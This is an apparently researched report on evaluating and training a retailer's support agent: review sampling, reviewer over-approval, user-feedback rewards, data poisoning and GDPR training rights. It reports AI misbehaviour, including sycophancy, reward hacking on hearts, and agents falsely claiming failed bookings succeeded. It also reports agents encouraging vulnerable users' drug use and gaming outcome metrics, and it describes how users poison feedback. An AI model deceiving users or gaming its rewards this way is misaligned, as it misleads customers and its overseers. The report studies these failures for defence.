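If reviewers find errors in 10% of 400 cases, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 7% and 13%. At five minutes a case, the review takes 33 hours. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

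The same 400 cases will probably miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance that the 400 include at least one example is 1 − 0.999^400, or 33%. The retailer would have about ten such cases a week, and its reviewers would usually see none of them. To have a 95% chance of catching one, they would need to review about 3,000 cases, which would take 250 hours. To find faults that are rare but expensive, reviewers have to focus on the kinds of cases where those faults are most likely.

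Suppose 1,000 of the week's cases involve refunds and 9,000 don't. Reviewers read 200 from each group and find 60 errors among the refunds and 10 among the others. That is 70 errors in 400 cases, or 17.5%, but refunds make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the work. To correct for this, they weight each case by the number of cases it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. Each refund case stands for 5 cases and each other case for 45:

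(60 × 5 + 10 × 45) / 10,000 = 7.5%

The targeted sample supplies 70 failures for training, while 400 random cases would supply about 30. But the targeted sample's estimate of the overall error rate is slightly less precise, with a margin of about 2.8 points instead of 2.6. Targeting suits a company that wants to find faults and collect examples, while random sampling is simpler if the company mainly wants to know how often the agent fails.

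Reviewers can also target the cases about which a model is unsure. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, showed how to send uncertain cases to people, rely on a model's predictions for the rest, and still obtain valid margins of error. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) adds the money at stake. Applied to the retailer, its rule sets the chance q_i of reviewing case i as

q_i ∝ m_i √(f_i(1 − f_i))

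where m_i is the amount of money involved and f_i is the estimated probability that the agent made a mistake. A $200 refund with an even chance of error is about 17 times as likely to be reviewed as a $20 refund with a 10% chance.

This rule works badly when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives the retailer's day-20 refunds a 1% chance of error because they match the policy document, but the document is out of date. Those refunds then get only a fifth as many reviews as equally large refunds that the model gives a 50% chance of error. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), targeting can give very noisy estimates when uncertainty scores are poor.

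A common safeguard is to mix targeted and random selection. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses

π_i = (1 − τ) π_i* + τ B/n

where π_i* is the targeted probability, B is the number of reviews the company can afford, n is the number of cases, and τ sets how much of the selection is random. With τ = 0.5 and 400 reviews for 10,000 cases, every case has at least a 2% chance of selection. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also adds random selection so that no case has a zero chance, because no weight can make up for a group that reviewers never see. The retailer should save each case's probability in its trace when it draws the sample, since it may be unable to work it out later.

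A language model can judge all 10,000 cases, but its count needs correcting too. If 7.5% of cases contain errors, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of good cases will flag 11.4% of all cases. The retailer also can't measure the judge's error rates once and keep using them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that these rates can change from one agent to another, so people need to check a new random sample whenever the retailer changes the agent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) advises drawing that sample with the same selection probabilities as the main sample, because a sample chosen for convenience can misstate how the judge performs on risky cases.

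### Approval without reading

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise the errors they see. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that people often don't. Much of this evidence comes from programmers, the heaviest users of agents so far.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

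Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own files. Even so, the decline suggests that each request protects a company less as the number of requests grows.

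Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), so the higher rate isn't strong evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions.

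Knowing the risks doesn't seem to stop people from approving an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes in the code reported closer review of several sensitive kinds of action, which is a reason for the retailer to show the order date, the current rule and the amount beside the approve button.

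Anthropic's remedy is to have another model automatically check each action, letting safe ones proceed and blocking risky ones. In the experiment, this check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has made it the default for most of its paid plans, but still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Independent results are less encouraging. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers in three widely used coding agents. The checkers wrongly approved 54–93% of actions that went beyond the user's request. The two studies tested different things, since an action can exceed its instructions without looking dangerous. When the researchers wrote out the missing rules for 132 such actions, the share wrongly approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate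 actions. A late refund looks harmless too, so the retailer would need to give a checker the 14-day rule.

### Reviewers who read and still miss errors

People also miss errors in work they have examined. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't use reviewers' confidence to decide which reviews to trust.

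Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants dealt with the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though the repair itself probably took up part of the difference. Having just seen an obvious failure also seemed to help. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With so few attempts, this is only suggestive.

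*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants corrected 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those they couldn't spot without understanding the rules of the task. The retailer's worst errors are of the second type, since a refund on day 20 looks normal to anyone who has forgotten the new limit.

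Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They made fewer corrections than the other half and missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The missed errors are a problem for a company that wants corrected answers as training data. It could have one person flag the errors and another write the corrections. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

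The agent's draft can also pull a reviewer's judgement towards it, which is called anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathologists by comparing their estimates before and after they saw an AI's. The score is how far a person moved towards the AI's answer, divided by that distance plus the remaining gap. Suppose a retail reviewer thinks a $10 goodwill payment is fair, sees that the agent has drafted $30, and settles on $25. The reviewer has moved $15 and is still $5 away, so the score is 15 / 20 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the reviewer didn't move, and 1 means they fully accepted the agent's figure. Anchoring can also make labels look more reliable than they are. Beck and colleagues point out that reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion may agree because they share its mistake.

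One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance, and that adding an explanation to the AI's answer can make over-reliance worse unless the explanation makes the answer easy to check. Deciding first takes longer, so the retailer might have reviewers do it for a random tenth of reviews and compare the results with the rest.

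As an agent improves, careless reviewing becomes harder to detect. If the agent is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 99% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes inserting cases with known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch, though it tested the idea with simulated reviewers. Most research on oversight uses similarly artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so a company needs to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

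The retailer could also use planted errors to correct its estimate of the agent's error rate. Suppose reviewers find errors in 6% of 400 random cases and catch 12 of 20 planted ones. If they miss real errors at the same rate, the agent's true error rate is about 6% / 0.6, or 10%. With only 20 planted cases, this estimate is imprecise. The catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would put the agent's error rate between about 8% and 15%. To narrow that range, the retailer would have to pool several weeks of planted cases. It would also have to keep all of them out of the training data.

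## Turning users' reactions into a reward

The retailer's reviewers can read a few hundred cases a week. Customers react to far more, at no cost to the company. They click thumbs up or down, rephrase a question, give up, or write back a week later. Training can turn any of these reactions into a reward. But customers judge a reply by how it feels and what they get from it, so a wrongly approved refund will usually please them.

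### Signals that users leave

Ratings are the easiest signal to read, but few people leave them. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about one question in 20 at NVIDIA, and users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in 1,000. With 10,000 cases a week, the retailer would get about 500 ratings at NVIDIA's rate, or about 50 hearts at Meta's rate if each case had five replies. Ratings also favour answers that agree with the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises studies in which people put more trust in models that agreed with them and rated those models as less biased.

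Edits are available only where a person checks a draft before sending it, as at Airbnb. A company can turn these edits into supervised examples and comparisons. It can also use the amount of editing as a reward, with fewer changes scoring higher, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes. This reward is easy to game, because a bland draft may need few changes, and an employee in a hurry may change nothing.

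Customers also show dissatisfaction in their next message by repeating a question or correcting the agent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how often this happens by labelling user messages in 109 chatbot conversations. In everyday conversations, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback on the previous reply, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. Most of the feedback was negative, and some of the rare praise was for answering requests the chatbot should have refused.

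This feedback is hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of its detections were wrong. A current model would probably do better. Training on the feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna, a model with 7 billion weights, to favour replies that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints. Its score hardly changed on short questions but fell from 26.0 to between 21 and 24 on longer, realistic tasks. When a stronger model used the complaints to rewrite the failed replies, training on the rewrites raised Vicuna's score on short questions but still lowered it on the longer tasks.

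Abandonment is common but ambiguous, because customers stop writing both when they have found the answer and when they have given up. Abandonment becomes a useful signal when the company can link it to a later event, such as a second contact about the same order.

Outcomes such as a reopened ticket can contradict ratings. At Taobao, customers whose chats the agent finished alone gave lower ratings but were not clearly more likely to return within a week. They may have disliked dealing with software even when it solved their problem.

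| Signal | Frequency | Delay | Main bias | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb or heart | Rare | Seconds | Favours pleasant, agreeable replies | Flatter the customer or grant the request |
| Employee's edit | Any draft a person checks | Minutes | Reflects personal style and effort | Write bland drafts |
| Repeated question | Common in long chats | Next message | Misses people who leave | End the chat early |
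| Abandonment | Common | Minutes to hours | Looks the same after success and failure | Keep the customer talking |
| Reopened ticket | A minority of cases | Days | Misses approvals that should have been refusals | Approve too much, or discourage complaints |

The bias in ratings favors breaking the retailer's 14-day rule. Suppose customers who rate their cases give a thumbs up to 90% of approvals and 30% of refusals. A reward model trained on these ratings will score approval far higher than refusal, even on day 20, when the rule requires refusal.

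### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe what happened when Meta trained a chatbot on hearts, which users leave by holding a finger on a message. They call the method *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (RLUF), which is also the paper's title. Meta chose hearts because their meaning is clear, because it has enough users to collect enough hearts even though they are rare, and because hearts were linked to retention (whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot).

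When a user's rate of heart reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of retention were 8% higher. A thumbs-up rate higher by the same amount was associated with 5% higher odds, and a thumbs-down rate higher by that amount was associated with 7% lower odds. Meta adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

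Meta then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the chance that a reply would receive a heart. Meta used a million training examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because very few would have had one at the natural rate. Given two new replies, one with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

P[Love] scores were even better at comparing whole chatbots. Meta took ten earlier versions of its model, averaged each version's scores on 10,000 fixed prompts, and compared the averages with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when real users tried the versions. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Han and colleagues conclude that the score can help decide which versions to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

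That correlation comes from versions that Meta had not trained to score well on P[Love]. Training on a reward model's score can make that score less reliable, as also happened at Meta's character chat service (described in the section on testing). P[Love] was also known to be poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals.

For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The versions differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts, and all three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

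| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are large in relative terms but amount to only about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. If the retention figures refer to the share of messages with hearts, even the 28% gain would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of retention. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of the new versions stayed longer.

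The paper describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, but its figures show that both got worse. It reports helpfulness losses of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because adding a constant to every score would change them without changing which replies the reward model prefers. The gaps between scores are more informative. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means that a person would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's roughly 56% of the time. They would prefer it over the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

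Training also made the chatbot say goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The aggressive version learned this association and began to overuse sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in this version. But the moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

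Asking fewer questions would harm customer support, because the retailer's agent has to ask what a customer means by "switches off too early". The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which are poor guides to what a retailer's customers need.

### How the weight changes the winning reply

A simplified calculation shows why the weight on user reactions matters so much. Suppose a reply's total reward is

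R = 0.7h + 0.3s + wd

where h is its score for helpfulness, s for safety and d for user delight, and w is the weight on delight. An honest reply scores 0.80, 0.90 and 0.20. A flattering one scores 0.70, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Weight on delight | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| w = 0.3 | 0.890 | 0.985 |

Without the delight term, the honest reply scores 0.085 higher than the flattering one. Delight raises the flattering reply's score by 0.6w relative to the honest reply's, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds about 0.14. A company that raised w slowly might see no change in which reply scores higher until w passed that point.

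Meta trained helpfulness, safety and hearts as separate tasks, each with its own prompts and reward model, instead of adding up each reply's scores in this way. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the hearts task, the flattering reply would therefore beat the honest one by 0.80 to 0.20 whatever the weight. The weight only determines how much the hearts task influences training relative to the other two, which may be why "bye" became more common even at a weight of 0.1.

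Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a stricter rule that would count hearts only if a reply already scored well for helpfulness. In the example, a minimum helpfulness score of 0.75 would exclude the flattering reply, no matter how much weight hearts were given.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people when they needed correction. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

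OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and a small group of users liked the update in A/B tests, which compare versions on live traffic. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it launched the update because the users had liked it.

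*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with current and former staff. It reports that in the A/B tests, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

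In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the rate at which users return each day takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it was also higher with the sycophantic version. People may keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them, which weakens Meta's case for using heart reactions as a reward, since that case rests partly on the link between hearts and retention.

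The episode is weaker evidence about cause than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Withdrawing the update didn't entirely remove the problem, because ChatGPT went back to a March version that was among the last couple of updates OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B results are good.

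### Simulated users and a vulnerable minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on users' ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery. They had other language models play users, talk to a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and rate its replies. They then trained the model on these ratings with KTO, a method that needs only "good" or "bad" labels and no paired answers, and repeated the process with the new version.

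In one setting, the agent tried to book a trip, but its tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the agent mentioned it. Over repeated rounds, the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of travelling.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, the researchers described only some of the users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and had these vulnerable users reward it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when they were 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while treating everyone else properly. A random review of 400 such conversations would include about eight with vulnerable users, and the rest would look fine.

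Adding general safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, although it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false claims of success, but the agent learned to steer people away from booking instead. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

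Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. All of these models are now old and small, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that such ratings can produce a harmful agent, but not of how often real customers would give them.

### Evidence from newer models

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when people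 had acted on the assistant's advice or judgement against their own values, and many of those people expressed regret.

The study also tested whether a reward model would share this bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best. The share of problematic choices changed little when the reward model had more replies to choose from. Such a reward model therefore seems safer than raw thumbs ratings, though it did not correct the problem. The test only selected among finished replies, so it does not show what repeated training on thumbs ratings would do to a current model.

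Feedback is not the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

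These models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and their developers had trained them on prepared comparisons rather than live customer ratings, so the result doesn't rule out thumbs ratings as a cause of sycophancy. It does suggest that the retailer's agent may be sycophantic before any customer rates it, and that removing ratings from training won't fix this. When the retailer uses employees' replies as supervised examples, it also needs to check them for unjustified agreement.

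Ratings also depend on who gives them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preferences and found only a weak overall bias towards agreeable replies. But on moral claims that called for correction, users voting on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different prompts and replies, so differences in their instructions may explain only part of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to have reviewers judge whether a refusal was right, and to rely on customers only for how it felt.

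The agent's context can also increase inappropriate agreement, even without any training. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A retailer that shows its agent each customer's history should test the agent with and without that history.

Suppressing agreement can also go too far. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that a model accepts a user's claim much as it accepts other information in its context window, so training against sycophancy could make it less responsive to context in general. The retailer's agent still needs to accept a customer's correct complaint that a parcel arrived a week late, so the retailer should test it with customers who are right as well as customers who are wrong.

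### Do better rewards solve the problem?

Supporters of learning from users can argue that these failures come from asking for ratings too early or relying on a single reward. They would ask for ratings after the outcomes are known and add separate rewards for safety.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for waiting. They trained two shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. A language model playing the customer rated one assistant immediately after the chat and the other only after a simulated outcome had revealed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. They then had 200 people each use one of the two assistants.

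| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Right after the chat, people were about equally happy with both assistants. A company that compared the two only on immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to reject the one that misled its customers. The models were small, and the outcomes were unusually clear because a television either had the required resolution or didn't.

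Waiting helps only if the person giving the rating learns of the mistake. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs were still satisfied, and a customer who is refunded by mistake probably will be too. The retailer therefore needs to use outcomes it observes itself, such as refunds that the accounts department reverses.

An agent can game outcomes too. If reopened tickets count against it, it can keep them down by approving every request. If a booking agent earns its reward only when a booking appears in the system, it gains nothing by lying about a failed booking, but it might still benefit from avoiding difficult ones, so the company also has to count requests the agent never attempts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found its agent exploiting gaps in the reward during live training, as a later section describes.

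Separate safety rewards have a mixed record. Meta used one, and safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both trained versions. A general safety reward is also unlikely to penalise a polite but late refund. If the retailer also uses a language model to judge quality, the wording of the judge's instructions can affect how the agent behaves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions emphasised these values, though the researchers chose them because they were likely to have this effect.

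For the retailer, a strict order of checks is safer than a weighted sum. A program first checks the date and fails any reply that grants a late refund, whatever the customer thought of it. Training then compares customer ratings only among replies that made the same correct decision. If customers like 40% of courteous refusals and 20% of curt ones, training can use that difference to improve the agent's tone, while the much larger gap in ratings between approvals and refusals does not affect the reward.

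The agent could still learn to soften a refusal by hinting that an exception might be possible later, so reviewers should read a sample of the best-rated refusals as well as the worst-rated ones.

### Deliberately poisoned feedback

Some users may rate replies dishonestly to change the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could cause lasting changes to a model that affected everyone. These changes led the model to produce false facts, less secure code and invented financial news. Companies therefore can't assume that ratings affect only a model's style.

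How often such an attack works on new prompts depends on the model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons used to train two models. Both learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned examples, but on new prompts the attack succeeded 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that larger models are not inherently more resistant and often extend the poisoned behaviour to more situations.

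The retailer gets only about 500 ratings a week, so one person could poison 10% of them by submitting 50. If the retailer accepts one rating per completed order, that person would have to place 50 orders to have the same influence, since each order accounts for only 0.2% of the week's ratings. The retailer should also look for groups of accounts that reward the same unusual claim, and check the facts in highly rated replies against its own documents before training on them.

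Some attacks will get through, so the retailer needs to record which account each rating came from and which training run used it. It can then remove the suspect ratings and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. Before release, it can ask the old and new versions the same factual questions and investigate any answer that changed without a reason.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a method that provably limits the damage from an attacker who adapts during training, and tests it on learning from helpfulness ratings. The reward model in that test was a linear formula applied to features from an older language model, so the guarantee does not carry over to a full LLM agent.

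None of these defences would stop the retailer's honest customers from teaching the agent to approve late refunds. They use real accounts and rate once per order, so their ratings don't look suspicious. The date check has to stop those approvals from being used as good examples.

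## Deciding which business records may be used for training

The retailer's date check can show that a case is a good example, but the retailer also needs the right to train on it. Even the trace of a correctly handled refund contains a customer's name, address and complaint. The retailer may use those details to refund a kettle, but its right to train a model on them depends on the kind of record, where the customer lives and what the retailer has promised.

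### What the traces contain

The first step is to list the sensitive information that the records contain. Almost every trace identifies a customer, because the agent looks up orders by name, email address or customer number. Refund records hold payment details, and some customers type a full card number into the chat. Customers also volunteer health details, as when one writes that the kettle's lid came off and burned her hand. Passwords and access keys can appear in the agent's calls to other software, or in a message from a customer who can't log in. Staff messages include opinions about customers and colleagues. The agent's instructions may contain confidential rules, such as how much goodwill money it can offer a customer who threatens to leave.

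A list of the company's databases would miss much of the sensitive information, because the riskiest details are in free text. Staff therefore have to read a sample of cases. Even if 400 random cases contain no card numbers, as many as 75 cases a week could still contain them.

The retailer needs no legal analysis to decide whether to train on passwords and keys. The agent can learn to handle refunds without them, so the retailer should remove them from its training data and replace any live key it finds in a trace.

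### Who controls the records, and for what purpose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the retailer's customers in the EU even if the retailer has its headquarters elsewhere. Under the GDPR, the retailer is the controller of its support tickets because it decides why and how to use the personal data in them. The vendor that hosts its agent is usually a processor, which means it handles the data on the retailer's instructions. Storing the tickets doesn't give the vendor the right to train its own general model on them. If the vendor trains a model on them for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own justification.

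The retailer may also be a processor. If it answers customers on behalf of other shops that sell through its website, it needs those shops' permission before it trains on their cases.

A controller must also state a specific purpose when it collects personal data, and any later use must be compatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, the controller considers how closely the two purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is, what harm could follow and what safeguards exist. If refund tickets were collected to answer refund requests, training a support agent on them is fairly close to that purpose, while selling them to an AI developer is much further from it.

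The retailer can add training to its privacy notice for future tickets, but that doesn't settle whether it may train on tickets it collected under the old notice. According to PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its privacy terms to allow AI training.

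### Training clauses in software contracts

Many software contracts let the vendor use customers' data to "improve" or "enhance" its products. These clauses often predate generative AI, and PYMNTS warns that they can extend to training unless the customer negotiates a limit. It cites an analysis of data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, in which 92% of AI contracts claimed rights to use data beyond what the service needed, compared with a market average of 63%.

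Those figures don't show that 92% of vendors are allowed to train on customers' records. A right to use data beyond the service could cover only security checks or usage statistics, and a court might read an old "improve" clause narrowly.

Vendors also have a reasonable case for learning from how customers use their products. Airbnb's models improved when it trained them on fresh cases, and a vendor that learns from one customer's failures can prevent the same failures for others. Anthropic makes a similar argument in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), telling consumer users that their data will help it detect harmful content more accurately and improve its models' skills, such as coding.

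The customer's main worry is that competitors will benefit from a model improved with its records. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, imagines a manufacturer that gives a vendor twenty years of equipment records. The vendor removes the names and serial numbers, but its model can still learn which mix of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a breakdown three weeks later. Rival manufacturers that use the same model may then benefit without seeing any of the records. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak" and points out that a clause requiring the vendor to delete the data when the contract ends may not remove what the model has learned.

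Both sides can get much of what they want if the vendor trains a separate model for each customer and uses only statistics, such as how often a tool fails, to improve the shared product. The retailer's contract should explicitly mention training and fine-tuning, and specify what happens at the end of the contract to any model trained on the retailer's records.

Large AI developers often set different terms for training on consumer and business data. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on new or resumed conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. It would keep those conversations for five years, instead of the 30 days that apply to users who refuse. The change did not apply to customers on its commercial terms, including Claude for Work users and companies that use the model through its API (the connection that lets other software use the model).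 OpenAI made a similar distinction in March 2023, when it stopped training on API customers' data unless they opted in.

Anthropic presented the policy change as a choice for users. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allows training unless a user turns the setting off. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic required existing users to make a selection but also changed the default. Wheeler adds that Anthropic may still process some content from users who opt out.

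This difference matters to the retailer even if it buys only business products. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a personal Claude account, the consumer terms apply to it and the retailer's contract no longer protects it. The five-year period also applies to feedback that consumer users send about Claude's answers.

### Consent and legitimate interest

The GDPR requires one of six legal bases for every use of personal data. One is performing a contract, which covers the refund but not training, because the retailer can refund a kettle without training a model. For training, the retailer's realistic options are consent and legitimate interest.

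Consent means that customers freely agree to this specific use and can change their minds later. The retailer doesn't have to ask first if it relies on legitimate interest, but customers can object. It must also have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and check that customers' interests and rights don't outweigh its own.

The retailer has a stronger argument for legitimate interest if it uses little data. It needs about 400 examples to teach the agent to recognise faulty goods, and it would struggle to show that it needed all 80,000 cases from the same eight weeks.

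Training on health details is harder to justify. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the GDPR prohibits using such sensitive data except in narrowly defined cases. Legitimate interest is not one of them, so the retailer should leave the mention of the burned hand out of its training data unless the customer has explicitly agreed.

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and kept a version of this amendment. The amendment is not yet law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its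 own position in February 2027, and the institutions must then agree on a text.

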